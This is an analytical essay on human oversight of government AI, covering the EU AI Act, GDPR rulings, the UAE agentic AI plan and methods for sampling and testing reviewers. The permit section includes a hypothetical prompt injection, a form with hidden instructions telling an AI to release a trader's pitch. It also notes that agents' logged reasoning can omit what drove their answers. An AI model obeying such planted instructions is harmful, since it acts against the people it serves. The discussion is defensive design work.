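It is unclear whether people must oversee a system well or only have what they need to do so. A high-risk system must be one that people can "effectively" oversee. On a narrow reading, "can" means only that effective oversight must be possible. The provider supplies the controls and the deployer supplies trained staff, but neither guarantees that the staff will catch errors. The references to "enabling" overseers support this reading, as does the fact that a software company can't control how tired a civil servant is.

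*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes Article 14 more demandingly, as a list of abilities that oversight personnel should have and that an auditor could test. Gaube and colleagues go further and measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels of ambition. The lowest is for a person to take over when the system fails, the next is for the person to detect its errors, and the highest is for the person and the system together to perform better than either would alone.

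Article 14 clearly covers the first level and seems to cover the second, because overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". It does not require the third, so a ministry could comply even if its reviewers and its model together made slightly worse decisions than the model alone.

An invented test shows what depends on the answer. Trained reviewers get 100 recommendations that the testers know are wrong.

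| Test condition | Errors caught | Most likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip on screen, 6 minutes per case | 80 | None apparent |
| Only "income above limit" on screen, 6 minutes per case | 15 | The provider's design |
| Payslip on screen, 50 seconds per case | 20 | The ministry's staffing |

All three arrangements might comply on the narrow reading, because each has trained reviewers with a working override button, but that reading gives too little weight to the word "effectively". If competent people with enough time still miss 85 of 100 errors, it is hard to claim that they can effectively oversee the system. The provider shouldn't be liable for the third result, though, because its product worked well when reviewers had time to use it. In that case, it matters more whether the ministry gave reviewers the "necessary support" required by Article 26.

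This middle reading fits the text best, though it doesn't settle what share of errors overseers must catch. A court might accept 60 errors caught out of 100 for a small housing supplement but not for a decision to take away someone's entire income. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

### When a score is itself the decision

Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so its limits on solely automated decisions could apply to Anna's current housing system. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. Governments would mostly rely on the third exception.

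In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an authority to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it refused to disclose the details, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

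The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed the woman a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

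The ruling is about contracts, but its reasoning also fits a tax authority that scores people for a welfare ministry. Within weeks, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body, the Austrian employment service. The service wanted to use a system to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, with advisers making the final decision. The court sent the case back to a lower court because the outcome depended on how far the estimate would determine what the advisers did.

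The Court of Justice did not say what percentage of decisions must match a score before an authority "draws strongly" on it. Officials who suspend the benefits of 940 of the 1,000 people with the highest fraud scores might have investigated every case properly and found that the score was usually right. A blind test like the one with 400 old files would help a court tell whether the officials had relied on the score.

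Under the SCHUFA ruling, a ministry can still use such a score if a law authorises it and protects the people affected. This protection usually means letting them obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which weighs its interests against hers.

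This kind of explanation could be more useful to Anna than the formula. If the ministry told her that she would have received the benefit with a monthly income of €1,400 instead of €2,900, she would immediately see that it had counted her back pay.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers both the organisation that produces a score and the one that acts on it, which the AI Act's duties do only in part. But it protects one person at a time. Anna can challenge her own refusal, while the ministry may never learn that 119 other people have the same complaint.

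### What applies in October 2026

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Since May 2018 |
| The AI Act's bans and its rule on staff knowledge of AI | Since February 2025, apart from the bans that the Omnibus added |
| Registration (Article 49) | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27 for the uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products, where relevant | From 2 August 2028 |
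| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the duties began | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged and made only modest changes to Article 27. A ministry can now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same analysis twice. But if it copies too much, it may leave out harms that have little to do with personal data. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, so a ministry can't postpone all its analysis until 2027.

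The Omnibus doesn't settle whether authorities must register high-risk systems before December 2027. The European Union delayed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth. But the delay does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk (in the first section) and Article 26 (in the third), which forbids authorities to use unregistered high-risk systems. An authority that registers nothing before December 2027 would therefore probably have a good defence.

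The rule on staff knowledge applies now, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. A short course could satisfy this rule without preparing employees to challenge a fraud score.

The duties were delayed mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. Providers need the standards because a company that follows an officially recognised one can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without them, every provider has to work out for itself what effective oversight of a benefits model involves. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

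Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft around the time the Omnibus was published in July. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, paying particular attention to local public authorities, among others. These could usefully explain how much time a reviewer needs, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them.

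The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI changes became law.

The transition period for existing systems could matter more to the public than any of this. If Anna's ministry launches its eligibility model in June 2027 and doesn't change the design, it has until August 2030 to comply. If it redesigns the model in March 2028 to handle back pay correctly, and the change is significant, the high-risk duties apply immediately. A ministry with a small budget might therefore put off the repair. The supplier can also keep selling an unchanged model after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements, if it lawfully put at least one unit on the market or into service before then. An authority that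 buys the model in 2029 could therefore use it for more than a year without doing a fundamental-rights assessment.

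## AI agents across half of a government: the United Arab Emirates plan

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move 50% of its federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Most of the systems in the British, American and European cases give an official a recommendation or a score. An agent may also act on the recommendation and pass the result to another agent before any official sees it.

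### What the Cabinet announced

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the aim as agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". The second remark describes what the technology can do and doesn't specify which decisions the government will hand over.

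Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs it. During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and federal entities on how well and how fast they adopt the change, and on how well they master AI tools.

The Cabinet approved two data policies at the same meeting. One makes digital records the official source of core data. The other has public bodies collect data once and share it across federal and local entities and the private sector. This should spare people from submitting the same document repeatedly, but it also means that one wrong entry can affect more decisions. If Anna's ministry had such a policy, her reviewer might hesitate to believe a payslip over a tax record with official status. The policies call for continuous checks on data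 quality, which would need to include a quick way for reviewers to dispute an entry.

In May, the Cabinet approved the first services to convert, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These categories are too broad to show which decisions agents will make. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that each entity's minister or head will lead a team to convert at least half of the entity's services and operations. The teams set their own targets and indicators.

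The government is also training all 80,000 federal employees. Al Bayan's *محمد القرقاوي*, a report on a speech by Al Gergawi, says the government will link the training to promotions and aims to make 80,000 people as productive as 800,000. An official who now handles 20 cases in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each, and would have about two minutes at ten times the output.

Nearly all these incentives reward adoption. A director who delayed an agent because her reviewers had missed too many of its errors would look slow under the April criteria, and her team would miss its target.

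### What was running by November 2026

The government launched its first four agents in May. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them as mostly helping staff. One supports procurement teams, another helps verify data and review taxes, and a third finds information for employees who deal with the public. The fourth manages IT services and helps technical teams fix faults. Al Gergawi's ministry was also running about 140 AI assistants, according to Al Bayan. Official Arabic texts use the word "assistant" for agents too, so it is unclear how many of the 140 act on their own.

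In June, 50 federal entities began 90-day sprints to develop agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court both set themselves a higher target of 75% and created awards for the best agents, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. But the project's first phase consisted mainly of training staff and assessing services, with some projects due to start operating in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*.

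On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal entities will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an agent that will let people request government services in their own words from March 2027. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that all federal entities have to connect their services to Mira. Two days later, the government named 17 national and international partners for FedAI, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

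It is unclear how much of the 50% the government had reached by then, or what counts towards it. The April announcement referred to autonomous decision-making, while the November strategy refers to "models supported by Agentic AI". The difference may only be due to translation. But a ministry with 100 services could reach the target by giving staff a drafting assistant for 50 of them, or by letting agents decide cases in 50 of them, and letting agents decide would need far more oversight. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said that 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services. He thought problems of trust and accountability still limited fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

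### The government's case

The government expects agents to cut costs, raise productivity and make services faster. Mohammed bin Talia, who leads the work on public services, also argues that they will spare people paperwork. People now have to find the right service, work out its requirements, supply the documents and follow up on the result. With an agent, he says, people will only have to explain what they want, and the government will do the rest.

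This could help most where people find it hard to deal with officials. In Australia, the outcome of a penalty interview often depended on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves. An agent that collected medical records or payslips for them, with their permission, might have made those interviews fairer. It could also have asked Anna about her back pay before anyone recommended a refusal.

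The November strategy aims to cut the time for government operations by at least 50% and to improve the quality and accuracy of their outputs by 90%. The accuracy target is ambiguous. If officials now decide 95% of cases correctly, accuracy can't rise by 90%, but the number of errors could fall by 90%, from 500 in 10,000 cases to 50. An entity could confirm that drop only if it had measured its officials' error rate before introducing the agent. Al Bayan reports an earlier aim to raise the accuracy of decisions by 100%, which, taken literally, is possible only where officials get no more than half of them right.

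### Scale, opacity and the burden of proof

In an opinion piece published soon after the April announcement, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless for three main reasons. An agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas an official's usually harms one. Each step an agent takes builds on the last, so by the time the harm is visible, nobody can reconstruct its cause. The burden of proof also falls on the public, as it did with Robodebt.

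Besides the Dutch and Australian scandals, they cite Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing how much home care disabled people needed. Some people lost 20% to 50% of their care before the courts stopped the systems.

None of these systems was an AI agent. They are good evidence of what happens when an agency applies a bad rule to many people, and the Emirati plan could let this happen in many more places. The objection about opacity is more specific to agents, but it depends on how an agency builds them. Five agents that keep good records could leave a clearer trail than five officials who discuss a case by telephone. Whether the burden of proof shifts depends on how an agent handles a disputed record. It would reduce the burden on the person disputing the record if it looked for the missing evidence itself, and increase it if it treated the official record as final.

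Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine that an agent freezes a mother's childcare benefit, and her appeal goes from one automated system to another without reaching a person. The government has since addressed this on paper, in a design guide that its national committee for agentic AI issued in August. The guide covers how people can object or make corrections, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). Under the guide, an agent must explain its steps and get the person's approval before it acts. In exceptional cases, it should transfer the request to a qualified employee with all the details, so that the person doesn't have to repeat them.

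That last feature is convenient, but the agent's summary can leave out important facts. Australian officials who talked to job seekers often learned decisive facts that were missing from the file. If the summary omits the mother's explanation for a bank transfer, and the employee doesn't ask about it, handing the case to a human changes nothing. The employee should at least see the mother's original words and ask her whether the summary is right.

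The guide also can't ensure that the employee has the time or authority to reverse what the agent did. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) promises "human support when needed", but an employee who can only explain the decision would arguably meet that promise.

### A red line on livelihoods

In October, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, explained how the government had arrived at 50%. It had mapped all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, the risk from a mistake was too high, "so we're not even looking at them", Gulf News quoted him as saying in *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He also said the government would not let an agent make decisions that affect someone's livelihood.

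This plan is much narrower than the April announcement suggested. It fits The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), in which officials remain responsible for setting priorities and for judgements with serious consequences. It also seems to rule out the frozen childcare benefit. To reach 50%, though, the government would have to convert about five in seven of the services it considers suitable. That gives an entity behind on its target a reason to classify a doubtful service as low-risk, much as American agencies can avoid safeguards by deciding that a use isn't high-impact.

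The red line is also difficult to apply to a whole service. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Renewing a foreign worker's residence permit looks like similar paperwork, but a worker who is refused can lose the right to stay and work in the country. Many people's livelihoods also depend on a business licence.

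An entity could classify outcomes instead. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 permit renewals, approves 9,500 and sends the 500 possible refusals to officials. Reviewing these at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. The agent would still save nearly all the time, and only officials could refuse a renewal.

The agent could, however, harm a worker without refusing his application. If it can't read his employer's filing, it may keep asking for the document until his permit expires. No refusal would appear in the statistics, because his application would still be "incomplete". It would help to send the case to an official after two failed requests, or ten days before the permit expires.

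Some of the most serious decisions are few enough for people to make. The state housing programme has issued more than 75,000 support decisions since 1999, worth over AED 54 billion, according to WAM. That is about 11 per working day, at an average of AED 720,000 each. Even at three hours per decision, about five officials could make them all, so there is little reason to let an agent do it.

### A permit that passes through five agents

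Agents can hand cases to one another, which changes what a reviewer has to check. Suppose Layla sells food from a kiosk outside a railway station and applies to move to a larger pitch beside a park. Both pitches need a permit, and other traders are waiting for her current pitch. Five agents handle the application.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Reads Layla's form, photographs and list of equipment |
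| 2. Records | Finds her current permit and the details of both pitches |
| 3. Rules | Checks whether her kiosk meets the conditions for the park |
| 4. Release | Gives up the station pitch and offers it to the next trader |
| 5. Issue | Issues the park permit and tells Layla |

If each of five agents is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that a case finishes without an error is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Out of 10,000 applications, about 490 will contain at least one error. To get that down to 100, each agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. With 20 steps at 99%, only about 82% of cases would finish without an error.

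The errors may well not be independent. If all five agents run on the same model and fail on the same unusual applications, they could make all their mistakes in the same 100 cases. The other 9,900 applicants would then face no errors, but the agents could not catch each other's mistakes because they would all be wrong in the same cases.

An early error can also mislead a later agent, as the payslip checker's errors did in Anna's ministry. Layla's kiosk has a gas cooker, but the park allows only electric ones. The intake agent misreads her equipment list and records an electric cooker. The rules agent then correctly finds that an electric cooker is allowed.

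### Where to put the approval

Suppose an official has to approve each permit just before the fifth agent issues it. She notices a gas cylinder in the photograph and refuses the park permit. Her decision is right, but it leaves Layla without a pitch, because the fourth agent has already given the station pitch to another trader, who has moved in.

The approval has to come between the third and fourth agents. At that point the official can see what the rules agent concluded, and Layla still has her old pitch if the official refuses. Issuing the new permit before releasing the old pitch would also be safer, but the approval should still come before both steps, because Layla may spend money on the move as soon as she receives the permit.

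The department could also make the release reversible by holding the station pitch for 14 days before offering it to anyone. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, spoke at the same event as Al Olama and argued that governments should be able to reverse what agents do, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). In Layla's case, the hold would only leave a pitch empty for two weeks, but holding an emergency payment for that long would be much worse.

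Even a well-placed approval doesn't catch errors made after it. In the example, the first three agents introduce an error into about 297 of 10,000 cases. If officials correct 80% of these, about 59 remain. But the last two agents then introduce errors into about 199 more, for instance by releasing the wrong pitch. The official should therefore approve exact actions, such as "release pitch 14 and issue a permit for pitch 52", and the software should block anything else.

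Asking her to approve all five steps would be worse, because giving 50,000 approvals instead of 10,000 invites approval fatigue. Members of the public could get it too if agents ask for approval before every action, as the Emirati guide requires. Layla's approval is still useful because she can check the facts. She can't be expected to know the park's rules, but she knows that she has a gas cooker, so she may spot the error if the agent shows her what it has recorded.

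### What the agents must record

Every federal agent has to connect to a "control tower" that logs each action and what Al Olama called each "thought". Humans and other agents audit the agents continuously, he said. If the rule works as he described it, an unlisted agent couldn't run, which would solve a problem that the British register and the American inventory both have. An overseer could also look up every agent that uses a faulty model, if the log includes the model's name and version.

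For Layla's case, the log would need at least the following information at each handover.

| Handover | What the log must record |
|---|---|
| Intake to records | The documents Layla sent, and the facts the agent took from them |
| Records to rules | Each record the agent used, where it came from and when someone last updated it |
| Rules to official | The version of the rules, the result of each test and anything the agent couldn't check |
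| Official to release | Her name, what she saw on screen, her decision and the exact actions she approved |
| Release to issue | What changed in the list of pitches, when, and how long anyone has to undo it |
| Issue to Layla and other systems | The permit, its conditions, the message to Layla and every system that received the result |

Each entry also needs the same case number, the agent's identity and version, and the authority under which it acted. With these details, an investigator can trace Layla's lost pitch back to the misread equipment list in a few minutes. The investigator can then search for other applications in which that version of the intake agent recorded an electric cooker.

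An agent's written "thoughts" are less reliable evidence than the data it received and the actions it took, because the agent can write out sensible reasoning that omits what determined its answer. An investigator would do better to start with the data and actions.

People can't read everything in such a log. At 40 entries per application, 10,000 applications produce 400,000 entries, which would take about 1,100 hours to read at 10 seconds each. Auditing therefore has to be automated, but an auditing agent built on the same model as the intake agent may misread Layla's list in the same way and report no error.

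### Identities, permissions and owners

An overseer can trace an action to an agent only if that agent has its own identity. If all five agents share one account, the log shows only that "the permit service" released the pitch, and nobody can block the release agent without blocking the other four. The federal government could need thousands of identities. ADNOC, the state oil company, trained 20,000 employees to build agents for their own jobs and now has 3,000 agents in active use, according to Dubai Media Office. At the same rate, 80,000 federal employees would have 12,000 in use.

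Separate identities also let the department limit what each agent can do. The intake agent needs to read Layla's documents but doesn't need to change the list of pitches, so the department can deny it permission to do that. Suppose a rival trader uploads a form with a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to release Layla's pitch. Without that permission, the intake agent couldn't release the pitch even if it tried to follow the instruction.

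The intake agent might still ask the release agent to do it. If the release agent trusts any message from another agent, the limit on the intake agent achieves nothing. So the release agent has to look up the official's approval itself, in a record the other agents can't write to.

Al Olama compared the planned permissions to those in banks, where one person makes a transaction and another checks it. This works when the two make different mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. An independent checker who misses 10% of them lets 10 through, while a second agent that shares the first one's weaknesses and misses 60% lets 60 through. For decisions that are hard to undo, the checker should probably be a person, or at least a different kind of system.

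Aben Pagar, a consultant at the firm Konexo, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that every AI system should have a designated owner responsible for its performance, risks and compliance throughout its life. He also thinks Gulf governments' rules are often stronger on paper than in daily practice.

Somebody has to be responsible for the whole permit process, including what passes between the agents. Five owners would not be enough for Layla's case, because the owners of the rules agent and the release agent could each fairly say that their agent had worked.

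At the October event, one of the ministers said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. Gulf News attributes the remark to Al Olama and WAM attributes it to Doumba, so it may not be a statement of Emirati policy. The principle is sound for a single agent, but if the city runs the intake agent, the land registry runs the records agent and a licensing authority runs the other three, Layla could spend weeks finding out which institution should repair the damage.

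### Suspending an agent that others depend on

Suppose the records agent starts returning old information about pitches, and 12 services each use it for 400 cases a day. Switching the agent off stops the fault but leaves people to do 4,800 lookups a day. At five minutes each, those lookups take 400 hours a day, which is the work of about 57 officials.

The department has less drastic options if it knows what the 12 services do with the answers. Perhaps only two of them take actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a pitch. About ten officials could do the 800 daily lookups for these two by hand. The other ten services could keep using the agent, but mark its results as provisional and recheck them after the repair. If the wrong records exposed people's private information, the agent would have to stop everywhere.

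Other agents may also react badly to the suspension. If the rules agent gets no reply about Layla's current permit, it should hold her case. But its developers may have programmed it to treat an empty answer as "no permit". It would then reject her as an unlicensed trader. The department can test for this by suspending the records agent on a quiet morning, with officials ready to take over, and watching what the other agents do.

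After the suspension, someone still has to find the cases the agent affected. If the fault lasted three days, the agent was used in 14,400 cases, including 2,400 in the two services whose actions are hard to reverse. With a good log, officials can start with those 2,400 and contact people before a deadline passes or a pitch goes to someone else.

The Emirati platform, FedAI, could make suspensions faster. It includes a single secure gateway through which, Gulf News reports, federal entities will reach both commercial and open-source models. If a model proved faulty, whoever controls the gateway could presumably block it for the whole government at once. That would also stop every service that relies on the model, including those where it works well, so the government needs to know in advance which services can switch to another model and which need staff to take over.

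Al Olama's public remarks covered logging and auditing, but press reports of them don't mention who may suspend an agent or how quickly. In November, the University of Dubai and several other institutions announced a guide that explains which tasks need direct human approval and how an organisation can restrict an agent's permissions or suspend it, according to WAM's *University of Dubai, AIJRF announce guide to agentic AI governance* (2026). The guide also sets out a right to request human review of automated decisions that affect a person's rights or interests. But it is professional guidance that federal entities don't have to follow.

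## Sampling, reviewer tests and stopping rules

If a government can't give every recommendation a 6-minute check, it can review all those on the most consequential decisions and a sample of the rest. To do this well, it needs to know how many errors a sample is likely to reveal, how many its reviewers will miss, and what result should make it stop a system.

### Ranking systems by consequence

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's automated systems into four impact levels, which determine whether a person has to make the final decision. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules, so it would apply to Anna's housing system and to a scheme like Robodebt. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*,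 it also applies to a system that only supports a decision, so a department can't avoid the directive by pointing to the official who signs the letter.

Departments work out the level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

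| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person | The department's top official |
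| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. The current questionnaire still links human involvement to the impact level.

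Levels like these could help the government with 40 functions, 40 reviewers and 20,000 recommendations a day. Suppose four of its functions are at Level III or IV. Checking all 2,000 of their daily recommendations takes 200 of the 280 reviewer hours available each day. The remaining 80 hours are enough for 800 checks, or about 22 for each of the other 36 functions.

Under the Canadian scoring, a system with 90 risk points scores 53% and belongs in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department earns enough safeguard points, the score falls to 45% and that requirement no longer applies. Some safeguards, such as a good appeals process, reduce harm, but others, such as consultations and audit trails, don't make a wrong refusal any less serious for the person who receives it.

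The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its supplier's model could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has investigated the same model and found problems. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, when they should know more, but any answer they still don't know would lower the score again.

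The department also assesses each project separately. A tool that reads income figures from payslips might look like Level I, even if a Level III system relies on those figures to refuse benefits. A central overseer could correct this by giving every system at least the level of the most serious decision that depends on it.

### How many recommendations to check

For the lower levels, the government needs a random sample large enough to have a good chance of finding a problem. Let *p* be the share of a system's recommendations that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen recommendation is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* recommendations in a sample are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find at least one error with 95% probability, the reviewers need this second chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives:

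n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers need to check a sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that they recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they will find errors in 0.5% of recommendations, and the sample needs to be 598.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Sample if reviewers recognise every error | Sample if they recognise half |
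|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 3.45% | 86 | 173 |
| 1.47% | 203 | 407 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI summaries of clinical notes that found omissions in 3.45% of cases and invented content in 1.47%. It points out that a person checking one item at a time can miss errors this rare.

The sample size hardly depends on how many recommendations a system makes. A function with 50,000 recommendations a day needs the same 299 checks as one with 500, so for large systems sampling takes much less work than full review. Across 40 systems, the total is 11,960 checks, or 1,196 hours at 6 minutes each, which is a little over four days' work for 40 reviewers. If the reviewers recognise only half the errors, the number of checks doubles to 23,920.

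With 800 checks a day for the 36 lower-impact functions, the government could complete a sample of 299 for each in about 13 or 14 working days. It would have to keep repeating the sampling, because a supplier might update its model the day after a clean result.

A sample with no errors suggests that the error rate is probably below 1%, but a function that makes 500 recommendations a day could still get four or five wrong daily. And if all 40 systems had an error rate of exactly 1%, about two of them would pass by luck. If reviewers found a single error, they would need a larger sample to estimate how common the problem is.

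### Separate samples for rare groups

A general sample can fail to reveal that a system works badly for a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants have irregular pay, and the system gets 20% of their cases wrong but everyone else's right. The overall error rate is only 0.4%. A random sample of 299 applicants will include about six with irregular pay, and has a 30% chance of containing no errors.

If the ministry samples people with irregular pay separately, it needs to check only 14 cases to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Those 14 checks are more useful here than 299 spread over everyone. Fourteen are enough only because the error rate in this group is so high. If the rate were 1%, the ministry would again need to check 299 cases from the group.

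The ministry also has to know which groups to look at, and it may not record who has irregular pay. Front-line staff and people who help claimants can suggest groups that analysts wouldn't think of. When the ministry combines the samples to estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight each group by its actual size, or the extra cases will distort the result.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

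The ministry can measure what share of errors its reviewers recognise by planting some in their queue. It takes closed cases with known answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, and mixes them in with their ordinary cases. The software must stop decisions on these test cases from reaching real claimants.

The ministry should count both how often reviewers accept incorrect AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance. A test that counted only over-reliance would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected everything, because she would catch every planted error.

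Such a test would distinguish the hypothetical housing offices A and B, even though their override rates are the same. Reviewers in each office overrode 18 wrong recommendations, but they catch 90% of planted errors in A and only 18% in B. Dividing 18 by each share gives an estimated 20 wrong recommendations in A and 100 in B. These estimates hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

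*EduPanel* (2026) ran a test like this by planting errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts did rather badly. They detected 29% of the errors when the rating was wrong by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the 960 cases in which the AI was correct. A ministry should therefore count how often reviewers change the decision, since a reviewer who doubts a refusal but still approves it hasn't helped Anna.

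The time allowed for each case should match ordinary working conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that the AI improved participants' performance overall, but automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. Participants under pressure did move closer to the AI's wrong answers.

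Results from studies of other people may not apply to a ministry's own staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the studies showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for trained benefits officers, and a good reason to test them on their own caseload.

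Planted errors should include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems to review. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, material Litvak had deleted from the papers. A ministry could remove a medical report from a summary and see whether reviewers ask for it. Using several AI systems as extra checkers also looks promising, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could take up all the reviewers' time.

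Planted tests are less reliable for judging individual reviewers than for judging teams. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors spread across a team, the margin of error for the team's rate falls to about 10 points either way. Testing too often will also make reviewers more alert than usual, so the results will overstate how well they perform in everyday review.

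### Recording a judgement first

Reviewers can also read the file and record a preliminary decision before the software shows them the system's recommendation, then make their final decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, although people preferred and trusted designs that didn't make them decide first.

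Recording the first judgement also gives the ministry better data. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) uses it to count how often people switch to an incorrect recommendation. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases and initially disagrees with the system in 40 of them. She switches to its answer in 30, and a later check shows that the system was right in 18 and wrong in 12. An ordinary log would show only that she agreed with the system in 190 of the 200 cases. With her first judgements on record, the ministry can also see that the system corrected 18 of her mistakes and led her to abandon 12 correct decisions.

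This method saves the reviewer very little time, because she has to decide every case herself. She might also start entering quick guesses just to see the recommendation. The ministry could limit the method to high-impact decisions and a random share of the rest, which would still produce the data and give reviewers regular practice at deciding without the system.

In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also rejected more of its correct advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask a peer, over-reliance sometimes fell without this side effect. A reviewer who is unsure about Anna's payslip should probably be able to consult a colleague, but these results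 don't show that every case needs a second opinion.

### Asking for reasons in both directions

IPIC's caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Some evidence suggests that extra work like this discourages people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

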